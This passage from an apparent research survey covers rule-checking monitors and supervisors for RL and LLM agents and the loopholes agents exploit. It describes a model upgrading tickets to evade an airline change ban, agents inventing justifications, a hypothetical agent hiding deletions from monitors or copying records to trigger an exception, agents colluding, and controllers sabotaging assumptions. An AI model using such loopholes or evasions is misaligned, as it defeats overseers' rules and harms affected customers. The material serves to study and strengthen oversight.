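A shield for N1 also gives no guidance after a violation. If its model is wrong and the agent deletes a record without approval, every later position is unsafe, so the shield provides no basis for choosing to restore the record over any other action.

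### A theorem prover at every step

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) built a supervisor that uses defeasible deontic logic and can rank actions even when none of them complies with the norms. They tested it on a Pac-Man agent that must not eat ghosts.

At each step, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are edible, and the available moves. It turns these into facts and adds the constitutive norms that apply. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost could be in the cell to the north at the next step. A theorem prover combines this norm with the ban on eating ghosts to derive a ban on moving north. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and Pac-Man's trained policy selects the move it ranks highest from the rest.

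If the norms forbid every move, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It takes each move in turn, assumes that the move is obligatory, runs the prover again and computes:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

Assuming that a move is obligatory defeats the rules against it, so a move that breaks more rules gets a lower score. The policy then chooses among the highest-scoring moves. Like any simple count of violations, this score gives every rule the same weight.

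The supervisor can also apply contrary-to-duty norms. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In a position from an earlier game where Pac-Man could not avoid a violation, the supervisor now recommended only standing still, because moving would have broken both rules.

The supervisor cut the number of ghosts Pac-Man ate per game from 1.74 without norms to 0.043, and the win rate stayed at 91%. The prover usually took about a millisecond. In nearly all violations, Pac-Man was in a corridor with an edible ghost on each side. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it lets Pac-Man walk into such a trap. A shield with an accurate model would block the move that leads into the trap.

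Neufeld and colleagues tried to prevent violations by also forbidding Pac-Man from eating the power pellets that make ghosts edible. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts but won only 14% of its games. One reason is that its policy had not learned about the rule. When the supervisor blocked the best move, the policy's second-ranked move was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay still until a ghost caught it.

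In another test, eating one ghost lifted the ban for the rest of the game. Across 1,000 games, violations rose from 43 to 55, and Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think Pac-Man learned to enter positions where it could not avoid a violation because eating ghosts earned extra reward. The rise is small enough to be chance, but their explanation is plausible because the supervisor filters Pac-Man's moves without removing the reward for a violation. They suggest withholding that reward during training.

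### Checking tool calls

An agent built on a large language model acts mainly by calling tools. It names a tool, such as one that deletes records, and supplies the arguments, such as a record number. Several systems published in 2026 check these calls against temporal rules before the tool runs.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present a system called ContrAgent. Its rules are LTLf contracts, each consisting of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. In one example, the agent must not issue a refund before someone approves it, and no refund may exceed $42. We can write this guarantee as:

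(¬refund U approve) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

The proposition "refund" is true when the agent calls the refund tool, and "amount ≤ 42" is true when the number in the call is at most 42. Other propositions test the text of a result, the caller's permissions or the number of calls so far. Ordinary code evaluates them all. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call and returns a message that identifies the rule and, where possible, the step the agent should take next. (Because the formula uses U instead of W, it also counts a session as a failure if nobody requests or approves a refund.)

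Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, such as banking and healthcare. Company procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Supervision | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
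| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, putting the procedures in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The benchmark's own scoring determined whether the agent succeeded, but Xiao and colleagues built their contracts from the benchmark's procedures, so the results show that ContrAgent reliably enforces a clear procedure, not that it would interpret an ambiguous one correctly. On recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models, the same contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts' coverage.

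### Following a value through a run

Some violations involve several calls that each look harmless. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. It estimates how the camera moved, uses the estimate to pick out moving objects, and passes the result to the car's planner. The rules require the agent to validate certain files, including the motion estimate, before using them. The agent validated only the final result, which passed the check even though the estimate behind it might have been wrong.

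VIGIL's rule language has six temporal forms, including absence ("this never happens") and precedence ("this happens only after that"). A rule can also use a variable to require that two steps involve the same value. The rule the agent broke is a precedence rule that allows a step to use x only after an earlier step has validated x.

VIGIL converts each call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or failure) and part of the output. Reading a file produces the same kind of event whether the agent uses a dedicated tool or types a command. A solver then checks whether the events contradict the rule. If they do, it identifies the call responsible, and VIGIL can block that call before it takes effect.

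On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs. Claude Opus 4.6, judging each run as a whole, caught 48 and raised 5 false alarms. Li and colleagues labelled the runs by hand, using a reading of the policies separate from VIGIL's formulas. The test measured only detection, not whether a blocked agent would go on to finish its task. Each run took 4.4 seconds to check, mostly to translate the policy into rules. A company could do that translation once and reuse the rules.

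VIGIL can miss a violation that happens inside a script. In one run, the agent called a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required a check between these two steps, but VIGIL detected only one call to the script. The records agent could hide a deletion from a monitor in the same way.

### Helping a blocked agent to comply

A blocked agent may repeat the same call or find another way to break the rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax". The evidence for it comes from a single study, and ContrAgent's results on SOPBench were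 far better, perhaps partly because its messages can include instructions for the agent's next step.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, make such advice central to their system. Their example is a manual for booking business trips, which requires the agent to check the distance before booking anything:

¬(train(x, y) ∨ flight(x, y)) W distance_checked(x, y)

Here x and y are the origin and destination. The system, MENTOR, tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not allow the agent to book a trip to Montreal. This avoids the flaw in the formula for N2, which did not identify the record.

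MENTOR uses the rules to build a game between the agent and its environment, as in the original shields. It marks unsafe calls and calls that advance the task. When it blocks a call, it quotes the relevant part of the manual and suggests another call. If the agent's model exposes its next-word probabilities, MENTOR can also set the probability of an unsafe call's name to zero. A solver checks conditions on call arguments that LTL handles badly, such as whether the agent may book business class.

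The manual allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seats are left. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason. MENTOR has a separate language model read the user's request and record whether it gives such a reason, so the agent cannot make the proposition true by asserting it. This counts in favour of the removal thesis, but the protection depends on where the label comes from as well as on the formula.

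Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. On a set of airline tasks, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 34% to 61%. On retail tasks, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate only from 23% to 26%. Both sets of tasks came from a benchmark the team had created, and the benchmark's own evaluator scored the runs. On the banking tasks from SOPBench, which other researchers created, MENTOR raised the success rate from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1 and from 82% to 90% for Qwen3.6. Labelling cost at most 1.2 cents per task on the team's own benchmark, and the added delay was negligible.

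The rules in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) can refer to individual calls and values, and their propositions come directly from the recorded calls. For example, G(search → F cite) requires the agent to cite something after every search. Elkoussy and Perez compare two responses to a violation. Under "block-and-warn", the system blocks a call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the system ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

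Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of seven models, and the average score rose from 0.76 to 0.85. Soft-block was the worst condition for four of the seven, because it gave them no chance to recover from their mistakes. However, Elkoussy and Perez scored compliance with the same formulas they enforced. The accuracy of the agents' answers, which they scored separately by exact match, rose by only about 2 percentage points under block-and-warn.

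Another of their experiments shows a risk of scoring agents by the rules they are given. They tested whether every file or function named in an agent's answer had appeared in a tool's output. When they told the agents to answer only from tool output or refuse, the larger models passed more often, but mostly by refusing. A refusal names no files or functions, so it passes the test vacuously.

### Translating policies from prose

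Companies write most of their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formulas. Greenman and colleagues found that even researchers often get LTL formulas wrong, and language models make mistakes too. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations had the right meaning. Those translations were into PDDL, a language for planning problems, so the rate for LTL could be quite different.

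VIGIL's false alarms provide more direct evidence about temporal rules. Li and colleagues attribute them to errors by the language model that translated the policies. In one case, a policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for rescheduling a single event. A translation that made a rule too narrow would let violations through, and a solver would not detect the error because it checks runs only against the translated rule.

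MENTOR uses several language models to look for such mistakes. One translates the manual into formulas, and another writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program checks the formulas against these labels and sends any disagreements back for revision. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove the translation correct. Both models use the same manual, so they may make the same errors. Xiao and colleagues translate each formula back into English for a person to review, which should catch some of these errors, but the reviewer must still notice when a word such as "bulk" is missing.

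*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) tests the related skill of applying written rules to particular cases. The benchmark has 6,232 tasks on US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model can answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and run the program.

On the 35 hardest tax calculations, the best score was 44.4%, by OpenAI's o3 when it wrote Prolog without seeing any examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.2% by answering directly, but this difference means little with so few tasks. Examples raised o3's score on the hardest baggage tasks from 18.5% to 90.8%, but o3 did worse with them on the tax calculations.

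These scores come from older models, so they do not show what the best models can do now, but newer models may still make the same kinds of error. Many of the faulty programs ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer, so a company could unknowingly deploy one that applies a tax rule incorrectly.

Language models have also made errors with basic deontic concepts. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) found in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* that even the best models they tested were often inconsistent. For example, a model might infer "permitted" from "obligatory" but fail to infer "not obligatory" from "not permitted", although the two inferences are logically equivalent.

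### Safety, deadlines and the end of a run

Even a correct translation may be impossible to enforce by blocking actions. Li and colleagues trace this limit to Fred Schneider, who showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can enforce N1 by refusing the first unapproved deletion, but it cannot enforce a rule that the agent must eventually restore a record, because no single call breaks that rule.

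A monitor can still check such a rule when the run ends. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duties at the end of a session and records a failure if the agent ignores them. MENTOR prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is outstanding, unless the agent has reached its call limit. These methods work for an agent that books a trip and stops, but they are much less useful for one that maintains a database for months, because its run may never end.

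A deadline turns the duty to restore a record into a safety property, but blocking actions may still not be enough, because the agent can violate N2 by doing nothing until the day ends. A monitor can block every call except the restoration, but it cannot make a language model issue that call. To guarantee compliance, the company would need a program that can restore the record without the agent.

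A monitor may also detect too late that a tool call violated a rule. For example, it may not be clear whether a script deletes a record until the script has run. Xiao and colleagues note that ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the agent but cannot undo what the tool did. A monitor that checks only tool calls also cannot prevent harm that the agent does in its written replies.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent partway through a series of changes may leave a system in an inconsistent state. Suppose the records agent merges two duplicates by deleting both and then writing a combined record. N3 permits the deletions, but an audit begins before the agent finishes, and the monitor blocks the final step because another rule forbids changing the database during audits. The customer's information is then lost even though the monitor enforced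 every rule correctly.

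## Making a norm inapplicable on purpose

Suppose Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that he may eat an orange ghost to protect himself when it is next to him. Eating a ghost earns points, so an agent playing Pac-Man gains by deliberately moving next to orange ghosts. It can then eat them without violating the norm, and a monitor that applies the rules correctly will allow every move.

Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call this behaviour norm avoidance: the agent follows the formal rule but exploits a loophole to get around its purpose. People do this too. Alcaraz notes that dog adoptions rose worldwide during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because dog owners could go outside when others could not. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it.

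Norm avoidance is a kind of specification gaming in which the specification is a set of norms. Alcaraz distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward but does badly at its real task. An agent that avoids a norm may do its task well, but in a way the norm was meant to prevent.

### Copying a record

The records agent can avoid N1 by using N3, the exception for duplicates. Suppose it could close a request by deleting a record, but nobody will approve the deletion today. The agent copies the record into a temporary table. The original now has a duplicate, so N3 permits the agent to delete it. That night, a routine job empties the temporary table, and the customer's information is gone, although nobody decided that it should be. The agent never violated N1, so N2 does not require it to restore anything.

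Larger penalties do not help. Take the earlier numbers, 10 points for the deletion and a penalty of 6, which a restraining bolt cancels for duplicates. If copying a record costs 1 point, the loophole is worth:

10 − 6 + 6 − 1 = 9

Deleting the record openly and restoring it was worth only 1 point. If the company raises the penalty to 501, the agent will no longer violate N1 openly, but the loophole will still be worth 9 points because the bolt will now give back 501. An agent that puts avoiding violations strictly ahead of reward will also use the loophole, since it involves no violation.

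### Evidence from trained agents

Alcaraz reports noticing norm avoidance while testing another norm-following agent, but the published examples from reinforcement learning are weaker than they appear. Alcaraz attributes the orange-ghost rule to the Pac-Man experiments of Neufeld and colleagues, but none of their eight sets of norms contains it. The closest set lets Pac-Man eat orange ghosts at any time. The self-defence exception would also make little sense in that game, because Pac-Man can eat a ghost only while it is harmless.

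Alcaraz also cites Neufeld's *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (2024) as an example of an agent that violated norms in situations it could have avoided. In one test, a merchant enters a dangerous area that it could have bypassed, because the other route would force it through two others. The merchant deliberately commits one violation to prevent further ones. This is not norm avoidance, because no exception applies.

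Another of Neufeld and colleagues' tests comes closer. Pac-Man was forbidden to eat ghosts, but if he ate one, he was then permitted to eat another of the same colour. He violated the ban in 57 of 1,000 games, and in 11 of those he used the permission to eat a second ghost. But he had to violate a norm to get the permission, whereas the records agent never violates one.

The clearest case comes from a customer-service benchmark in which an airline's policy forbids changes to the flights on a basic economy ticket. The policy also lets passengers upgrade to another cabin, and passengers in other cabins can change their flights. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, got around the ban by upgrading the ticket and then changing the flights, sometimes planning to downgrade the ticket afterwards. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that this behaviour emerged without explicit instruction and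 persisted across several versions of the model. It counted as a failure on the benchmark, where the intended response was to refuse the change.

### Testing the definition

Alcaraz's formal definition applies to a single step. The step is norm-avoidant if an exception has defeated a norm, the agent does not do what the norm says, and at least one of these conditions fails:

- **E (external cause):** something other than the agent defeated the norm, and no path to one of the agent's goals complies with it.
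- **B (by-product):** the defeat happened on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

As written, this definition is too broad. Suppose a self-driving car must stay off the pavement unless the road is completely blocked. A tree blocks the road and there is no detour, so the car drives on the pavement. E holds, but B fails because the car has no fully compliant path to its destination. Since failing one condition is enough, the car's behaviour counts as norm avoidance, although it is the correct behaviour in Alcaraz's own tests.

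Alcaraz intends E to excuse defeats that the agent did not cause and B to excuse some that it did, so both will rarely hold at once. The definition requires only ¬E ∨ ¬B, so it classifies almost every use of an exception as norm-avoidant. It should require ¬E ∧ ¬B, so that a step is norm-avoidant only if neither condition holds. This fits Alcaraz's explanation that an agent should not cause the defeat of a norm and then ignore the norm, unless it was pursuing another task that it could not achieve in any other way.

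B should also require that the agent has no compliant way to complete the rest of its task. Suppose a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, and it becomes late by waiting at a busy stop because serving the extra passengers is one of its goals. It could make up the time by speeding or by shortening its next stop. Alcaraz wants it to shorten the stop, but without the added requirement B could excuse speeding, because the tram became late while pursuing a goal that it could not reach otherwise.

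With both changes, the definition gives the right result for the records agent. The agent caused the defeat itself, so E fails. Copying the record served no other goal, so B fails too.

### Who defeated the norm?

To apply the definition, the agent needs to know whether it caused the defeat. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) had already raised this problem for conflicts between norms. A parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital deserves no punishment, but an agent that created the conflict itself perhaps does. Neufeld left open how to tell such cases apart.

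Alcaraz's answer uses an estimate Q_D(s, a, n), which the agent learns for each state s, action a and norm n. When actions have predictable effects, the estimate is 0 if the agent can still prevent the defeat of the norm after taking the action, and −1 if it cannot. The agent is responsible for the defeat if it takes action a when some other action x would have been better in this respect:

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

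Copying a record has a value of −1 because it immediately makes the original a duplicate. Leaving the record alone has a value of 0, so an agent that copies it is responsible for defeating N1. If a faulty import had already duplicated the record, every action would have a value of −1 and the agent would not be responsible. The agent remembers its responsibility for the rest of the run, so it cannot escape responsibility by waiting a few steps before deleting the record.

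Ordinary Q-learning adds up future rewards, but Q_D keeps only the worst value on the best available path. If Q_D added up rewards, a longer path would look worse than a shorter one, because the agent receives −1 at every step while an exception holds. An agent that took a longer route after somebody else had defeated the norm would then count as responsible.

This definition is very strict when outcomes depend on chance. If two import tools have a 1% and a 1.1% chance of creating duplicates, an agent that uses the riskier one is responsible for any duplicates that result, even if it chose that tool because it was much faster. Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin for such cases, but tested the methods only in deterministic environments.

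### Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O

Alcaraz proposes three methods for choosing actions. Each makes a separate estimate for every objective and puts the objectives in a lexicographic order. With ≻ for "takes priority over", the orders are:

- **Lex:** V ≻ C† ≻ R
- **Lex-C:** V ≻ C† ≻ G ≻ C ≻ R
- **Lex-O:** V ≻ C‡ ≻ G ≻ C ≻ R

V stands for avoiding violations, R for the ordinary reward, G for reaching goals and C for complying with norms even when an exception has defeated them. C† is compliance with the norms that the agent itself defeated. An agent using Lex gains nothing by copying a record so it can delete the original, because the deletion counts against C†, which ranks above R.

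Lex does not discourage an agent from exploiting an exception that somebody else created, which is why Lex-C adds C. Neufeld's experiments on a tiny Pac-Man board show how much an exception can change an agent's behaviour. Agents trained under a ban on eating ghosts ate an average of 0.142 ghosts per game. When an explicit permission overrode the ban, they ate 0.851, the same number as an agent trained without norms.

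Lex-O (the O is for "opportunist") is more lenient. C‡ is the same as C† except that it excuses an agent that defeated a norm while pursuing a goal in an acceptable way. The agent may then use the exception for other purposes too.

All three methods need feedback during training about whether the agent complied with each norm and whether an exception held. They do not require advance knowledge of where an action will lead. Lex-C and Lex-O also need a list of the agent's goals and a signal when it reaches one. If the agent can achieve the same goal three times, the designer must list it as three goals. Lex does not need this list, which makes it easier to use in a large environment.

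### Six small tests

Alcaraz tested the methods on six cases, each with only a few states. In the two energy cases, an agent may buy power from the national grid only if it has taken less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. It can store the power it buys and use it when prices rise.

| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The road is blocked and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
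| 2. The road is blocked but there is a detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Taking less from the pool would let the agent buy power | Take the optimal amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Taking less would also let it share power with neighbours, which is a goal | Share, then buy power | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5. A tram could wait for extra passengers, then speed because it is late | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
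| 6. Serving the extra passengers is one of the tram's goals | Wait, then shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a method rated two paths as equally good, Alcaraz recorded the worse one, so the table does not overstate the methods' performance. The agent trained on reward alone violates the norm in cases 3, 4 and 6, so its failures there are not examples of norm avoidance. The tests lack the most useful comparison, which is an agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward. Such an agent would probably exploit the exception in case 3.

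In cases 3 and 5, the agent triggers an exception to earn more reward, while in cases 4 and 6 it triggers the same exception to achieve a goal the designer has listed. Whether the tram should wait for extra passengers therefore depends on whether the designer included them in the listed goals. The methods rely on the designer to decide in advance which reasons for triggering an exception are legitimate.

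Case 4 is also debatable. Alcaraz thinks an agent that shares power with its neighbours should be free to buy more, but recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees.

### A gap in Lex-O

Lex-O excuses an agent if its chosen action is among the best for reaching some goal and minimises violations, and if the agent can still comply afterwards with any norm it has defeated. Alcaraz's formula checks these conditions with separate estimates, so one possible future can satisfy the goal test while a different one satisfies the compliance test.

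Suppose closing requests is one of the records agent's goals and approval will never arrive. Copying the record is the best way to close the request, because the agent can then delete the original without violating N1. Copying also passes the compliance test, because the agent *could* copy the record and leave the original alone. Lex-O therefore does not count defeating N1 against the agent. The agent then deletes the original, because reaching a goal ranks above complying with a defeated norm.

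This gap does not appear in Case 3, because the energy agent cannot take less from the pool and then decide not to buy power. To close the gap, Lex-O would have to check that a single future both reaches the goal and complies with the norm.

### When using an exception is legitimate

People often create exceptions because they want others to use them. Suppose the company had written N1 as "Do not delete records", with an exception for deletions that a manager approves. An agent that asks for approval so that it can delete a record is doing what the company wants, even though it takes a step that defeats the norm and then does what the norm forbids.

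Alcaraz's methods treat asking a manager who will agree the same as copying the record. In both cases, the agent can do nothing, violate the norm, or take a step that triggers an exception and then choose whether to delete the record. If the rewards are also the same, any method that receives only information about compliance, defeat, goals and reward must treat the two cases alike. Lex and Lex-C would refuse to delete the record even after the manager approved, because the agent had asked for the approval. Lex-O would delete the record in both cases.

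The real N1 avoids this difficulty because it forbids only deletion *without approval*, so approval does not defeat it. The result depends on whether the engineer writes approval as part of the rule or as an exception to it. Alcaraz acknowledges that a program probably cannot distinguish default obligations from exceptions without more expert knowledge.

Since the 1990s, deontic logicians have discussed a related distinction between conditions an agent can control and conditions it cannot. The owner of an inland cottage cannot move it to the coast to get permission for a fence, but the records agent can copy a record at any time. The company could block this loophole by limiting N3 to duplicates that existed before the agent started work. But it could not limit every exception to conditions outside the agent's control, because then the agent could never ask for approval.

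The agent's intention does not decide every case either. It matters for the dog owners, since adopting a dog out of love is different from adopting one as an excuse to go out. But whether the records agent copies a record or asks for approval, it does so because it wants to delete the record. A company could test for this intention by removing the exception and checking whether the agent still takes the step. The agent would stop taking either step, so the test would also flag the request for approval as suspicious.

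The purpose of the norm distinguishes approval from copying the information into a temporary table. Approval means a person has decided to release the information, whereas the copy changes nothing that N1 is meant to protect.

Courts have reasoned similarly about tax. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court considered a woman who had created a company, passed shares through it and dissolved it within days, so that her profit would count as part of a corporate reorganisation and be taxed less. The Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to reduce their taxes. It set her motive aside and ruled against her because this was not the kind of reorganisation the statute was meant to cover. A US statute of 2010 sets a test of both purpose and effect. The taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax, and the transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's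 economic position apart from the tax saving.

A company could apply the same idea without a theory of intention by marking whether the agent may bring about each exception. The agent could seek approval freely, but under a method such as Lex, it would be responsible for any duplicates it created. Someone who understands the norm's purpose would have to make these choices, and some would be difficult, such as whether an agent that copies a record as part of a routine backup may later delete the original.

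The airline case shows how people can disagree about an exception. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5, it called the upgrade a legitimate solution, although the benchmark's expected answer was a refusal. An airline might be happy to sell the upgrade, or it might want basic economy passengers to keep their original flights whatever they pay. Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy said it was intended to prevent any way of changing flights. A language model can use such a statement directly, but someone would have to translate it into goals and norms for an agent trained with Lex.

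Alcaraz argues that norm avoidance should be easier to prevent in machines than in people. Humans can lie about why they adopted a dog, and a law strict enough to stop them would also stop genuine dog lovers. Artificial agents, Alcaraz claims, have no right to exploit exceptions and cannot have insincere or instrumental intentions. The claim about intentions is reasonable for a small Q-learning agent, whose estimates an engineer can inspect, but much less convincing for language models. In one run, for example, Claude described the upgrade in its written reasoning as a way to change the flights while staying "within policy".

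In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous instruction. The stronger models exploited the ambiguity to pursue that goal, reasoning explicitly about both the ambiguity and the conflict. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might therefore catch some norm avoidance, if the model writes down its real reasons.

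Agents could also avoid a norm together. If one agent copies a record and another deletes the original, the first has deleted nothing, and the second has an external excuse because it did not create the duplicate. Alcaraz acknowledges that the current methods do not cover such collaboration, and that someone who observes only one of the agents may not detect it.

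## What a formal norm leaves unstated

The records agent that copied a record in order to delete the original exploited an exception in its company's written rules. An agent can also exploit what a set of formulas leaves open: which facts make each proposition true, how the environment will behave, whether a rule's condition ever arises, and what to do about acts that no rule mentions.

### Labels that an agent can influence

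Suppose the agent overwrites every field of a customer's record with blanks. The labelling function makes d true only when the agent calls the database's delete command without approval, and the agent has not called it. The trace therefore contains no d, G¬d is true, and the checker reports that the agent complied with N1. The company could add a constitutive norm under which blanking every field counts as deletion. But the agent could then blank all fields except one, or fill the record with random text, and the company would need another norm.

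A label for the effect on the customer's information would cover more of these cases. For example, d could be true whenever information that staff could retrieve yesterday is gone today and nobody approved its removal. This label is closer to the company's purpose but harder to compute, so the company might have to use a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. Most research on training agents to follow norms doesn't address this difficulty. Neufeld and colleagues, for instance, take the labels in Pac-Man as given and concede that this would be a strong assumption in many real problems.

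Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, tested how labelling mistakes affect reward machines. Their agent had to learn the machine from its own runs in the office world, where it fetched coffee and mail or visited a series of locations. In the main experiments, the sensor for the first event in each task was right 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. An earlier method that treats every label as correct worked in the office with a perfect sensor but did much worse with an imperfect one. The new method, Prob-IRM, tracks how likely each machine state is and gives less weight to uncertain runs. It nearly matched an agent with a correct, handwritten machine on most tasks.

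With 80% accurate sensors, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did worse with four and failed badly with five. The longer the sequence, the less often the agent completes it without a labelling error, so it has fewer clean examples to learn from.

In a further test, the experimenters replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 runs. The classifier for the decorations that the robot must not step on was the least reliable. It averaged 0.59 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false detections, while the classifier for coffee averaged 0.94. A badly chosen threshold can also prevent a label from ever being applied. When the agent treated an event as real only if its probability exceeded 0.9, it rejected every event from sensors with 80% confidence. If this happened to the label for deletion, every trace would comply with N1.

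Random errors like these are less dangerous than errors an agent can seek out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, describe a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite, so it relies on an estimate of the chance that each cell contains gold. One method treats every dig as an independent test. If the robot digs k times in a cell with an estimated 30% chance of gold, its belief that it has found some becomes:

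1 − 0.7ᵏ

The calculated probability of finding gold is 51% after two digs and 92% after seven. But the cell either contains gold or does not, so the true probability stays at 30%. The trained robot dug in the same cell repeatedly.

A cleaning robot that used the same method often stayed in the foyer and became increasingly confident that the kitchen was clean without ever entering it. A simulated car with a forward-facing camera had to fetch a package without running a red light. When the car treated its best guess about each label as certain, it often reversed through the junction, which kept the light out of the camera's view.

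In all these tasks, training rewarded the agent according to the true labels, so the agent gained no reward just from holding a false belief. If the reward had depended on the mistaken labels, the agent would have had a direct incentive to look for situations that produced them.

Li and colleagues got the best results by training a network to predict the reward machine's current state from the agent's whole history, instead of judging each label separately. The network can learn that a second dig in the same cell provides no new evidence. Agents with this network did about as well as agents that received the true labels. But the network needs correctly labelled runs of the task for training, and it may have seen few examples of rare events. Unapproved deletions should be rare, so the records agent's company would have little data on the event it cares about most.

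### Making the environment misbehave

Some engineers use reactive synthesis instead of training an agent. A program takes a temporal formula and builds a controller that satisfies it however the environment behaves. Few tasks are possible in every environment, so the formula usually has the form "assumption → guarantee", which requires the controller to complete the task only if the environment behaves as assumed.

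Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this with a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player. Their smallest formal example has two propositions, r ("the environment makes a request") and g ("the system grants a request"):

(GFr ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → Xg)

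The assumption is that the environment makes infinitely many requests but never repeats one before receiving a grant. The guarantee is that the system grants each request at the next step. Now take a controller that never grants anything:

1. If the environment makes no requests, GFr is false.
2. If it makes one request and waits for a grant, it waits forever, so GFr is false.
3. If it makes another request without waiting, G(r → X(¬r W g)) is false.

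The assumption is false in every case, so the whole formula is true, and this useless controller is correct by the standard definition. The records agent could similarly satisfy the rule "If the backup server keeps coming online, the agent restores every deleted record" by blocking the server's connection.

GR(1) synthesis, a popular method that handles a restricted class of formulas, rules out the useless controller in this example. It requires the system to meet its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has met its safety assumptions. The controller violates G(r → Xg) one step after the first request, before the environment has violated any assumption. But Bloem and colleagues show that GR(1) no longer rules out such a controller if the engineer relaxes the guarantee to G(r → Fg), which only requires the system to grant each request eventually. No single step then violates the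 guarantee, so the controller can go back to granting nothing.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example that the synthesis tool slugs got wrong. A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows on the left and right, so the robot and the obstacle can change rows only in the middle. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. Since the obstacle could block the middle forever, the designers assume that it keeps visiting the other two corners.

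The designers wanted the robot and the obstacle to take turns in the middle. In the strategy that slugs produced, the robot waits until the obstacle moves to the upper row, then goes to the lower left corner and stays there. The obstacle can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the robot has no further duties.

The solution is to require a non-conflicting strategy, meaning that after any finite sequence of moves, the obstacle must still have some way to fulfil the assumption. A robot that parks in the obstacle's corner violates this requirement. The new algorithm finds the strategy of taking turns, and its running time grows with problem size at the same rate as that of ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

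Majumdar and colleagues point out that no additional formula about traces could replace this requirement. Suppose the robot sits in the obstacle's corner for a whole run and the obstacle never comes near. A robot that would have moved aside if the obstacle had approached produces the same trace as one that would have stayed put, but only the second is preventing the obstacle from fulfilling the assumption. Telling them apart requires examining what could have happened as well as what did, so a monitor that reads only the trace cannot do it.

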